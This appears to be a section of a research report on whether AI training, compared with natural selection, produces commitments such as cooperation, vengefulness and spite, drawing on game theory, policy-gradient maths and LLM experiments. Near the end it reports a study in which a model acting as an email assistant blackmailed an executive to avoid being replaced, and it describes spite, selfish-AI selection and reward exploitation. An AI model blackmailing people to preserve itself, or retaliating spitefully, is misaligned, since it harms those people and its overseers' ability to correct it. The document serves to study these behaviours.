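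*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) illustrates the rule with a hitchhiker stranded in the desert. A driver will take her to town if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival, and his predictions are right 70% of the time. She values being left behind at −$1,000,000. Once in town, she gains nothing by paying, so a CDT agent would refuse, for an expected result of −$700,000. An FDT agent would pay, for an expected result of −$300,700. In this report's terms, the FDT agent is committed, although she regards paying as the best choice and needs no emotion to make her pay. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent in the herder's place would chase the thief if more than 40% of thieves could predict its choice.

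Topper simulated 10,000 agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs to test whether agents following functional decision theory (FDT) would spread. Two cooperators got 7 points each and two defectors got 4 each, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got 1. The population began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and defectors, which represented causal decision theory. Each agent received a signal of its partner's type that was right 90% of the time, and FDT agents cooperated only when the signal identified the partner as another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8 points, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT agents eventually took over. They also took over when the signal was right about 65% of the time, but at 60% or less they always defected and had no advantage.

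FDT agents also took over when CDT agents started with a large majority, and Topper concludes from this that FDT can invade. But the FDT agents began cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. Until then both types defected, so selection favored neither. The number of FDT agents grew to that point because mutation turned a few agents in each generation into a random type. Without mutation, CDT agents kept their majority of about nine to one.

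The simulation also leaves out mimics. Suppose a new type sends the same signals as FDT agents but always defects. Among FDT agents, it would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, while they average 6.7 with each other. Mimics would spread until they made up about 44% of the population. FDT agents would then no longer benefit from cooperating, and everyone would get 4. FDT agents therefore need a signal that is hard to fake, just as Frank's honest people do.

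Topper left EDT out of the contest because of its problems and its unpopularity. But an EDT agent would also cooperate with a partner it believed to be like itself, so the prisoner's dilemma gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT. Topper's second game, in which both boxes are transparent, distinguishes FDT from EDT. The predictor fills the larger box only if it expects the agent to leave the smaller one behind after seeing both full. If the boxes hold 10,000 and 1,000 and the predictor is 99% accurate, agents who would leave the smaller box average 9,910 and those who would take both average 1,100. An EDT agent who sees two full boxes takes both, so selection would favor FDT.

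Topper suggests that norms such as honor may have become part of how people reason because others can partly read their intentions. The simulations support this only as a claim about behavior, since the agents inherit their types and none of them learns. In the main prisoner's dilemma run, an agent with no decision theory would have done just as well if it sent FDT's signal and cooperated with anyone who appeared to send it too.

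## 2019 to 2026: how gradient training selects differently from evolution

Bell and colleagues studied learners that estimate how much reward each action brings. Developers mostly train language models with *policy gradients* instead. These methods change the policy directly, in small steps toward higher reward. Under some conditions, natural selection moves in the same kind of steps. Whether the two processes favor the same dispositions depends on which consequences affect each step.

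### Mutation and selection as gradient steps

A neural network's behavior depends on its *weights*, a long list of adjustable numbers. The *gradient* of the reward gives, for each weight, the rate at which the reward changes as that weight changes. Gradient training repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that increases the reward.

Natural selection can change a genome by an average step proportional to the slope of fitness, as gradient training does, even though nothing in nature computes that slope. Suppose an animal's genome is a single number, the probability *p* of taking one box in the Newcomb model, and its fitness is its average winnings, 5 + 5*p*. A parent with a *p* of 0.5 has two offspring, at 0.51 and 0.49, whose average winnings are 7.55 and 7.45. If the better one has a 52% chance of becoming the next parent, *p* rises by an average of 0.0004 per generation.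 If fitness rose twice as steeply, the gap between the offspring would double, the better one's chance would be about 54%, and the average rise in *p* would also double, to 0.0008.

The same argument works for a genome of any length under six conditions:

- A genome's fitness stays the same over time and doesn't depend on the rest of the population.
- The genome has a fixed number of genes, and each can take any value on a continuous scale.
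- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are very small.
- Each generation consists of one parent and two offspring, and one of the two survives.
- Individuals do not mix their genes.

No real population meets all of these conditions. The last two are not essential, because the result also holds in a large population that mixes its genes thoroughly, so that whether each mutation spreads or disappears depends on its own effect on fitness. The first matters more, because in a population of cooperators and defectors, a type's fitness changes as the mixture changes, so there is no fixed fitness gradient to follow. Even when all six conditions hold, the size and randomness of the steps can differ from those of ordinary gradient training.

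Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a similar result for neural networks trained by random mutation, a method that keeps or rejects each mutation according to its effect on performance. When the mutations are very small, this training is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and the average over many runs follows gradient descent without the noise. In simulations, they also observed the correspondence with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

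These results make it reasonable to compare evolution with training, but they concern the slope of total fitness. In the example, that slope is +5 because the predictor fills the box more often for an animal with a higher *p*. A training method favors the same disposition only if it follows the same slope, and many methods follow a different one.

### Evolution strategies

Some training methods do compare whole models. An *evolution strategy* scores many slightly different versions of a model and moves the original toward the versions that did well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models with billions of weights. In each round, the researchers made 30 copies of the model, added small random noise to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies on the training problems. They then shifted the original weights toward the noise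 in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in those that scored below. Earlier versions of the method had needed 10,000 or more copies for networks with only a few million weights.

Qiu and colleagues tested the evolution strategy on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that asks for a way to reach a target from given numbers. For example, 950 can be made from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. One model with 3 billion weights solved 10% of the puzzles before training, 32.5% after the best reinforcement learning method, and 60.5% after the evolution strategy. The evolution strategy also did better on the other six models. The researchers report that it was less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. They suggest this is because it improves many similar models together rather than a single one, which makes the reward harder to exploit.

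Other researchers have made the method faster. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced a version called EGGROLL, which builds each copy's noise from much smaller tables of random numbers. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) cut the number of tests per random change from two to one. They compared their version with EGGROLL in fourteen settings, using models of up to 14 billion weights. Given the same training time, theirs did better in eleven settings and significantly worse in none.

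Developers could therefore train large models by comparing whole models. But a Countdown puzzle doesn't respond to the solver's disposition, so these experiments couldn't show whether such training produces commitments.

### What a policy gradient leaves out

A policy gradient compares actions. The model samples an action, receives a reward *r*, and changes its weights in proportion to

*r* × (slope of the logarithm of the probability of that action)

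Actions that bring high reward become more likely and the others less likely. For a language model, the action is the text it writes.

This formula contains no term for how the environment responds to the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the standard derivation can leave it out. The environment affects which results the model gets, but the model's weights do not appear in the environment's rules, so the gradient of those rules with respect to the weights is zero. A developer can therefore improve a policy without knowing how the world works. But the assumption that the rules don't depend on the weights is false in a Newcomb problem, because the weights affect what is in the box.

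The numerical model below shows how much difference this makes. It assumes a single situation, a predictor that knows the current *p* but not the next action, and a learner that averages over many trials before each change. The learner attributes the reward to the action alone.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let it adjust *p* itself. When it takes one box, the formula raises *p* by the reward divided by *p*. When it takes both, the formula lowers *p* by the reward divided by 1 − *p*. One-boxing happens in a share *p* of trials and averages 10*p*, while two-boxing happens in the rest and averages 10*p* + 5. The average change is therefore proportional to

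*p* × (10*p* / *p*) − (1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5) / (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − (10*p* + 5) = −5

The policy's actual value, 5 + 5*p*, has a slope of +5. The learner nevertheless keeps moving toward taking both boxes, and its reward falls to 5 from as high as 10. Each change would have increased the reward if the prediction had stayed the same.

Real systems adjust weights that determine *p*, usually through a softmax function. The softmax multiplies both slopes by *p*(1 − *p*), which shrinks them when *p* is near 0 or 1 but does not change their signs.

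GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, shows the omission clearly. It samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each by its reward minus the group's average. In the Newcomb model with *p* at 0.5, one-boxing averages 5, two-boxing averages 10, and the group averages 7.5. One-boxing therefore scores −2.5 and two-boxing scores +2.5. A policy with a better reputation would raise every reward in the group, but subtracting the average removes that benefit.

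*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives two terms that the standard formula lacks, one for how the rewards change with the policy and another for how the policy changes what happens next. Only the first applies in the Newcomb model. Raising *p* makes the box full more often, which increases the reward of either action at a rate of 10, so the corrected slope is −5 + 10 = +5.

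### When testing whole policies also fails

Comparing whole policies gives the right slope only if others respond to each version separately. Suppose an evolution strategy starts at *p* = 0.5 and tests versions at 0.4 and 0.6. If the predictor reads each version, the one at 0.6 averages 8 and the one at 0.4 averages 7. If it knows only the original model and fills the box half the time for both, the two averages swap.

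If the predictor recognizes a tested version with probability *v* and otherwise bases its prediction on the original, the slope is 10*v* − 5, which favors one-boxing only when *v* is above 0.5. Similarly, natural selection favored the herder's temper only when more than 40% of thieves recognized it. A method that scores versions the way natural selection does also depends on whether others can recognize them.

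An action-based method, for its part, can favor one-boxing if the prediction depends on the action. These are the slopes in five cases:

| What the trainer compares | Slope |
|---|---|
| Actions, when the predictor knows only *p* | −5 |
| Actions, when the predictor foresees each one | +5 |
| Actions, including those of a copy that the predictor runs | +5 |
| Policies, when the predictor reads each version | +5 |
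| Policies, when the predictor knows only the original | −5 |

In the second case, the predictor might know the program's random numbers in advance. One-boxing would then always bring 10 and two-boxing would always bring 5. In the third, the predictor runs a copy of the model once and fills the box if the copy takes one box. If the trainer counts the copy's choice as one of the model's own actions and credits it with the reward, the policy gradient includes the policy effect. If the trainer treats the copy as part of the environment, the slope is −5 again.

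### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

The same thing happens when a model plays the standard prisoner's dilemma against itself, where mutual cooperation brings 0.9, mutual defection 0.6 and lone defection 1. Two copies play once, draw their actions separately, and cannot see each other's choice. If one cooperates with probability *x* and the other with probability *y*, the first copy's average payoff is

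0.9*xy* + (1 − *x*)*y* + 0.6(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 0.6 − 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* + 0.5*xy*

Suppose the trainer credits each copy's action with that copy's own payoff. The slope then comes from changing *x* while *y* stays the same, which gives 0.5*y* − 0.6. Because the copies share their weights, *y* equals *x*, so the slope is

0.5*x* − 0.6

This is negative for every *x* from 0 to 1, so training always moves toward defection. Value-based learners playing against a copy of themselves could also settle only on defection.

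If both copies change together, each averages 0.6 − 0.2*x* + 0.5*x*², and the slope is

*x* − 0.2

| Chance of cooperating (*x*) | Average payoff | Slope from each copy's own action | Slope from changing both copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.35 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Even a method that accounts for the policy effect reaches cooperation only if the starting probability of cooperation is above 0.2. Below that, when one copy cooperates slightly more often, the other is usually defecting, so the extra cooperation lowers the pair's combined payoff.

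A developer can also get the second slope from an ordinary policy gradient by rewarding each copy with the sum of both payoffs, so that each copy's action gets credit for its effect on the other copy. But cooperating is then no longer a commitment, because it raises a copy's own reward whenever the other copy is likely enough to cooperate. With separate rewards, a copy still gains by defecting at the last moment.

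### Training methods that count the policy effect

Several groups have studied environments that respond to a policy, a field called *performative reinforcement learning*. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose loan approval rate changes the credit scores of later applicants. Most of the earlier algorithms in this field repeatedly observe how the environment responds to the current policy, retrain to find the best policy as if that environment were fixed, and deploy it. In the Newcomb model, if the learner starts by always taking one box, that box is always full, so the best reply is to take both. The box is then always empty, and taking both is still the best reply.

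Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish such *stable* policies from *optimal* ones. A stable policy, such as two-boxing, is the best reply to the environment it creates. In a problem with one situation, this is the same as strong ratifiability. An optimal policy, such as one-boxing, obtains the most reward once the environment has responded to it. Ordinary policy gradients tend toward stable policies. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* proves that, in a class of games where policies also change the environment, several learners each following their own policy gradient can come close to a stable equilibrium.

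Chen and Huang's algorithm instead estimates the slope by trying slightly different policies and comparing their results. They prove that it approaches an optimal policy if a term that rewards randomness is strong enough relative to the environment's response. Basu and colleagues keep the gradient formula and add the missing terms, which requires a model of how the environment changes with the policy. In a small simulated grid world, their method reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 rounds, while one retraining method stayed near 0. Basu and colleagues say this grid world is the only benchmark for such algorithms, so it is not yet known how well either approach works for large models.

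Developers can also introduce the policy effect by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a learner play a prisoner's dilemma in each round against its own previous action. Cooperating in one round benefits the learner in the next, but they set it to maximize only the current reward, so it should always defect. Simple learning algorithms did, but Q-learning sometimes cooperated.

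They then added *population-based training*, in which several learners run in parallel and the trainer periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This often led to cooperation. A learner that kept cooperating scored well because its past self had also cooperated, so the trainer copied it, even though the learner's own updates favored defection.

Krueger and colleagues count this cooperation as a failure, because the designer wanted a learner that ignored its influence on the future. They were worried about systems such as news recommenders, and in their simulation of one, population-based training caused users' interests to change earlier, faster and further. As a remedy, they moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another. This stopped the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well in the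 recommender simulation.

Companies may do something similar on a larger scale when they compare finished models and keep the training recipe behind the most successful one. If customers prefer a model known to keep confidences, that comparison includes the benefit of its reputation. But a company makes few such comparisons, while a single training run involves a great many updates, so the updates probably have much more influence.

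### Single models and small steps

A training run usually keeps one model, whereas natural selection acts on many individuals. This difference affects commitment less than one might expect. An evolution strategy with 30 versions still moves toward taking both boxes if the predictor cannot tell the versions apart, and a single model playing itself moves toward cooperation from starting points above 0.2 if the trainer credits both copies.

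A population, however, can keep a fully committed type alongside others. Frank's example settled at three quarters honest people and one quarter cheats, and someone who inspects such a population can pick out the honest ones. A single model can also cooperate three quarters of the time, but someone who inspects it will find one unreliable partner. Unless the model can tell its partners apart, it must use one policy with everyone it meets.

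Step size matters more. In Skyrms's population of clones, a few cooperators could take over from defectors because they cooperated fully from the start and earned 0.9 with each other. A mutant that cooperated with its clones only 10% of the time would earn 0.585, less than the defectors' 0.6. It would need to cooperate more than 40% of the time to out-earn them. Training that takes small steps from pure defection would never reach that level, even if it counted the policy effect.

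Robson's secret handshake has the same problem. A mutant needs both a gesture and a habit of cooperating with those who make it. Making the gesture slightly more often has no benefit if nobody responds to it, and responding to it slightly more often has no benefit if nobody makes it. A large mutation can succeed by producing both habits at once. Large mutations are rare in nature too, so gradient training differs from evolution here in degree, and the difference depends on where training starts.

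### The dispute over evolution as an analogy

Most of the public argument about this analogy is over a different question, whether a trained system will want what its developers trained it for. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it probably won't. Natural selection shaped people only for reproductive success, yet people use contraception. By analogy, training an AI system to get good results would not make it care about those results.

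Contraception shows that evolved desires can stop serving fitness when circumstances change. The herder's vengeful temper, if Frank is right, is instead a success of selection, which favored the temper because it deterred thefts. Someone could therefore accept either what Yudkowsky and Soares say about contraception or the claim that training produces commitments, and still doubt the other.

Quintin Pope criticized the analogy in 2023, arguing that natural selection never adjusted people's values directly. It shaped the brain's learning process and sources of reward, and each person then learned values from experience. Gradient training changes the trained system itself, so Pope considers learning within a lifetime the better comparison.

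Steven Byrnes takes a similar view in *natural selection vs gradient descent*, an online exchange from 2023. Byrnes thinks that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including its reward function, and contrasts this with the school of Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give learning a smaller role. He places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that school. But he also defends a modest version of their point, that evolution is a good example of how a system trained on some reward need not have the explicit goal of maximizing it. He adds that people who dislike the example can make the same point with others. In the same exchange, Charlie Steiner says that evolution may be the better comparison for future systems that do much of their learning about how to learn.

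This objection matters for commitment because the two levels can favor different things. The herder who learned from the results of each chase came to prefer doing nothing, since chasing an unknown thief left him two goats worse off. But suppose he is born with a taste for revenge that makes each chase worth an extra three goats to him. Each chase then feels like a gain of one goat, so he learns to chase. Natural selection depends only on the real goats, but it preserves the taste for revenge if enough thieves can recognize it.

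The Newcomb model works the same way. If taking one box brings an extra inner reward of *b*, the slope toward one-boxing is *b* − 5 when learning from actions, so any *b* above 5 leads to one-boxing. Selection based only on money favors learners with such a reward, because they end up with 10 instead of 5. Evolution could create a commitment through the reward system, and ordinary learning would maintain it.

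Gradient training usually has no such outer level. The developer chooses the reward, and the updates follow it. If learning within a lifetime is the right comparison, training resembles the part of human development that would unlearn a commitment, without the part that installed one. Pope's argument is meant to reduce worry that AI systems will turn out like evolved creatures, but it is also a reason to doubt that training will create something like honor from scratch.

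### Breeding dogs

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare training with selective breeding. A dog breeder controls the environment and decides which animals reproduce, just as a developer picks the training tasks and the rewards. Dogs have lower stress hormone levels than wolves and respond strongly to human faces. The breeds that attack people unprompted are mostly those bred for aggression. On this view, people's failure to maximize fitness is no more surprising than dogs' failure to do so, because both adapted to particular circumstances rather than to fitness in general.

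Supporters of the comparison with dog breeding think that training may work even better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient training can adjust every weight after each batch of examples. Language models also learn concepts such as what people want from a companion, which no dog's genome contains. But supporters concede that a model can understand a concept without acting on it, and that a highly intelligent dog might replace its owners with people who played with it more. Breeding shows that a selector can produce friendly behavior in familiar conditions, which is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's position.

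A developer who wants a model to keep its promises can reward it for keeping them, whether or not anyone can predict its behavior. Natural selection could favor honesty only through its effects. If keeping a promise lowers the payoff by 0.1, as it does against a cooperator in the standard prisoner's dilemma, a bonus of more than 0.1 is enough to offset the loss. Oesterheld's overseer can also reward behavior directly when she scores actions by her own standard instead of by the money they brought.

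However, breeding still selects whole animals. Suppose a farmer breeds from the dogs whose flocks lost the fewest sheep. A dog that looks fierce may keep thieves away without fighting, and the sheep it saves this way will count in its favor. If the farmer instead trained a single dog by rewarding it after each encounter with a thief, he would count only what it did in those encounters. In breeding, a person chooses the goal, as in gradient training, but animals are selected for their overall results, as in natural selection.

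### Starting from human text

Because language models learn from human writing first, they may enter reward-based training with a tendency to cooperate or keep promises that reward alone would not have produced. In the game between two copies, a model that already cooperates half the time starts well above 0.2. If the trainer credits both copies, that model will reach full cooperation, although a model that started out always defecting would keep defecting.

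If the trainer credits each copy's own action, training moves toward defection from any starting point, but it may take a very long time. With a softmax policy, the slope of 0.5*x* − 0.6 is multiplied by *x*(1 − *x*). The result is about −0.088 at an *x* of 0.5 and about −0.001 at 0.99, which is some 84 times weaker. A model that almost always cooperates seldom defects, so training rarely samples the higher reward for defecting. Because developers train for a limited time, a strong disposition to cooperate learned from human text could survive training even though every update works against it.

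## 2023 to 2026: could training produce spite and vengefulness?

Human writing contains plenty of revenge as well as cooperation, so a model could keep a taste for revenge through training, as it might keep a habit of cooperating. Reward could also strengthen or create such a taste. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes four ways in which training could produce *spite*, defined as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions.

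The definition covers ill will toward everyone, hatred of a particular group, and vengefulness, the wish to harm those who seem to have done wrong. It excludes punishment meant only to deter. The herder is spiteful if he wants the thief to suffer, but not if he fights only to deter future thieves. Macé and colleagues worry about spite because it makes conflict more attractive. If two AI systems destroy half the resources they are fighting over, the other's loss partly makes up for a spiteful system's own.

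### Four routes to spite

| Route | Training that favors it | Training that does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitment device:** others give way to a system they know to be spiteful | Games whose other players can read the system's disposition and respond to it | Tasks with no other players, or with players who cannot read it |
| **Direct proxy for reward:** harming others improves the system's own result | Zero-sum games, or keeping whichever model beats the rest | Scoring each model by its own results in games where harming others gains it nothing |
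| **Imitation:** the system copies spiteful people | Human examples that include pointless retaliation | Human examples chosen to leave it out |
| **Faulty generalization:** a useful tendency spreads to situations where it does harm | Rewarding punishment in a few situations and never testing it in others | Testing it in many kinds of conflict and penalizing excess |

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a model earns the same reward whether its goal is to win or to make its opponent lose. Training on such games cannot favor one goal over the other, but only the second would lead the model to harm someone when there was nothing to win.

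A model could learn vengefulness by imitation, without an opponent or even a reward. If it learns to predict what people do, it has to predict revenge that doesn't benefit the person taking it whenever people in its data take such revenge. It could also pick up a milder error from human negotiators, who often overestimate how much one side's gain must be the other's loss. To illustrate faulty generalization, Macé and colleagues point to human revenge, which often goes beyond what deterrence would explain.

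### What the commitment route requires

The herder example illustrates when training would favor spite as a commitment. Compared with a calculating herder, a hot-tempered one keeps three more goats when his temper keeps a thief away and loses two more when it doesn't. Suppose 80% of thieves recognize his temper, and three quarters of those stay away because of it, while the other quarter are too hungry to care. His temper then keeps away 60% of thieves. On average, it saves him 1.8 goats per thief (0.6 × 3) and loses him 0.8 (0.4 × 2), so natural selection favors it.

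If only half of the thieves who recognized his temper stayed away, he would save 1.2 goats and lose 1.2, and the advantage would disappear. It would also disappear if training updated him only on what he did after each theft, because the update would count only the 0.8 goats he lost. Training therefore favors spite as a commitment only if all of these conditions hold:

- Others can tell that the system is spiteful.
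- They treat the system better because of it.
- The training update credits the system's disposition with the resulting gain.

A model that trains alone on mathematics problems gains nothing from being vengeful, because the problems can't detect its disposition and don't become easier in response. Even when other agents do respond to a model's disposition, ordinary policy gradients omit the resulting gain, because it comes from their response to the policy itself rather than to the particular actions the model takes. Training against a scripted opponent that reacts to earlier moves can teach a model to retaliate, but only as a way to get more reward later in the game.

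The type of game also matters. Macé and colleagues single out games like Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. In equilibrium, two ordinary drivers who can't predict each other each keep going two thirds of the time and average 1.67.

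Suppose one driver is spiteful, and minds each point the other gets as much as losing half a point of her own. She will keep going whatever he does, because she would rather crash than let him win. If he can see this, he swerves, so she gets 5 and he gets 1. Two spiteful drivers crash and get nothing. In a large population where everyone can see who is spiteful, spiteful drivers would spread to about 77%, and everyone's average score would fall to 1.15. As with the two people fishing the same lake, the more one driver presses forward, the less the other gains from doing the same.

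### Selection by rank

Spite can also pay when nobody knows about it. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld explains how this happens in tournaments that reward the highest-ranked entry. Suppose that three models play each other, and that model A can secretly give up one point to make model B lose three:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
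|---|---|---|---|---|
| A does no harm | 10 | 11 | 6 | 9 |
| A harms B | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7.7 |

A trainer who keeps the top-scoring model would keep B in the first case and A in the second, even though harming B lowered A's score. If the trainer instead rewarded each model according to its own score, A would lose a point of reward by harming B.

Harming a single rival matters less in a larger field. Suppose that a model's success depends on how far it scores above the average of the others. If there are *N* models, giving up *c* points to make one rival lose *h* helps only if

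*h* / (*N* − 1) > *c*

If a model sacrifices 1 to inflict a harm of 3, the condition for spite holds with two or three models, breaks even with four and fails with more. The condition is Hamilton's rule with a negative benefit and the assortment of −1/(*N* − 1) found in small populations. But a large population offers less protection against spite if only two models have a real chance of winning. Oesterheld notes that if those two can recognize each other, their encounters are almost zero-sum however many others take part.

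GRPO, the training method that scores each sampled answer by its reward minus the group's average, would create the same incentive if the samples in a group played against each other. Lowering another sample's reward would lower the average, and this would raise a sample's own score under the same condition as above. When the samples answer a question separately, none of them can affect another's reward.

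Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each model plays only against models in the other group, and the organizers rank it only within its own. Because a model never competes with its opponents for rank, harming them does not improve its position. But each model meets only about half as many opponents, so its score is a less reliable measure of its ability. Outsiders could also restore the incentive to harm opponents by publishing a combined ranking.

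### Punishments that training never carries out

Macé and colleagues point out that training may leave a far too harsh punishment in place, because a threat that always works is never carried out. Their example is grim trigger, a strategy that never forgives a defection.

Suppose two copies of a model play the standard prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 90% chance of another round each time. Defecting against a cooperator gains 0.1. If both models then defect for one round before returning to cooperation, the offender loses 0.3 in that round, or 0.27 on average because the game may end first. This mild punishment is enough to deter defection. So is grim trigger, which punishes a single defection by defecting forever. Under either punishment, the models cooperate in every round and get 0.9 each time, so reward alone doesn't favor the mild one.

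The difference appears when one model defects by mistake. If that happens with nine rounds left, the mild punishment leaves each model 0.3 worse off, while grim trigger leaves each 2.7 worse off. A model could even have learned to respond to betrayal by destroying everything both sides own and still have received the same training score.

Macé and colleagues add that wanting to harm wrongdoers may be simpler to learn than working out how much punishment deterrence requires. If so, a network might learn the desire even though the calculation would score just as well. Mistakes during training would help correct this, as they did in Rosenstock and O'Connor's simulations. A developer could make some training partners defect at random, so that excessive punishments lower the reward.

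### Competition among AI systems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition among companies and countries will also select AI systems, whatever their trainers intend. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because many developers build different systems and competition determines which features become more common. Hendrycks expects this process to favor selfish systems, meaning systems whose traits expand their influence at people's expense, whether or not the systems intend this. For example, a system would count as selfish if it helped people build more intelligent successors that people understood less well.

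Selfishness in this sense differs from spite because a selfish system makes a sacrifice to harm a rival only if it gains by doing so. If Hendrycks is right, competition should remove pointless revenge and preserve the kinds of spite that benefit the system, such as harming close rivals or building a reputation for retaliation.

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that even ruthless market competition may not produce selfish AI systems, because developers can select for obedience and gentleness, as people did when they domesticated animals. They accept that it would if AI systems reproduced without human control. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic rather than dominant.

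These objections apply more strongly to how a system treats its users than to how it treats everyone else. A company might want a negotiating system with a reputation for punishing anyone who breaks a deal, much as an owner might want a guard dog that obeys him and attacks strangers. Selection for usefulness could therefore favor vengefulness toward third parties.

The dispute continued in 2026. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had exaggerated how close it was. They responded in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that such a threat justifies precautions even without scientific certainty. In their original paper, they had distinguished "breeder" settings, which people control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh, in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), find this distinction useful but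 want measurable thresholds, so that regulators can tell when a system's ability to evolve calls for controls.

### Retaliation and forgiveness in language models

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments against classic strategies. The prompt gave the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round and the moves so far, and told the models to maximize their total score. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. One tournament brought together small models from three companies, with a 10% chance of ending after each round. The models returned to cooperation at very different rates after a round in which only one side had cooperated:

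| | Cooperates after the other exploits it | Cooperates after exploiting the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | 62.6% | 64.7% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 9.1% | 15.9% |

The classic strategy *tit for tat* starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, so it never cooperates right after the opponent defects. A generous version forgives 10% of defections, about as often as Gemini did here.

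Gemini's severity looks more like calculation than a grudge. In another tournament, where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated in 2.2% of its moves, so it defected against opponents who had done nothing to it. Nearly all of its sampled explanations from that tournament mentioned how soon the match might end. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, and selection had eliminated it by the third phase. Gemini's rate of forgiveness rose from 3.4% to 11% when Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding a player that moved at random to a tournament with longer matches.

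A single round of the prisoner's dilemma can't reveal spite. Defecting against a defector harms him but also earns the player more points, so a vengeful player and a selfish one make the same move. To tell them apart, researchers need a game in which the player loses something by harming the other, such as the ultimatum game.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a richer setting, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Eight of the 30 possible actions were concessions, from minimal ones to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

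Threats seldom worked in these games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time, and 18% when tactical nuclear weapons were used. The few threats that did work came from models that had already shown they would follow through. The commitment route requires a known readiness to retaliate to change the other side's conduct, and here it often did not.

Known restraint could be worse. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 consistently announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond, and it lost all four of these games against other models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight.

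The setup offers a simpler explanation for the refusal to concede than pride or spite. Every game ended with one winner, so a compromise that spared both sides could still mean defeat. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, including one that was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that backing down would lead allies to defect. Under these conditions, a model that played its part faithfully would rarely concede.

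### Emotion concepts that change behavior

Researchers can also look for something like anger or spite inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is developed by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, including "spiteful", "vengeful" and "vindictive", they had the model write stories about characters who felt it. They averaged the model's internal activity over those stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a pattern of activity that represents the emotion. They could then *steer* the model by adding the pattern to its activity, or subtracting it, while the model worked.

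In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering it toward desperation raised this to 72%, and steering it toward calm lowered it to zero. A little anger also made blackmail more common, but a lot of anger reduced it again, because the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten him with.

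This anger could not deter anyone, unlike the temper in Frank's theory, which other people know about in advance. The executive had no warning, and once the secret was out, he had no reason to give way.

Steering shows that these representations affect behavior, but not that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions, and *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Anthropic's claim with what scientists know about how emotions work in living creatures. A vengeful person can stay resentful for months, whereas these representations follow whatever emotion is most relevant to the text the model is about to write. A model may still be able to act on a grievance from earlier in the conversation by looking back at it.

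Sofroniew and colleagues think the model inherited these representations largely from human text, since they are much the same before and after the later training that turned it into an assistant. On emotionally charged prompts, that training made the "spiteful" and "obstinate" patterns less active and the "gloomy" and "brooding" patterns more active. In this model, at least, it seems to have weakened spite instead of creating it.

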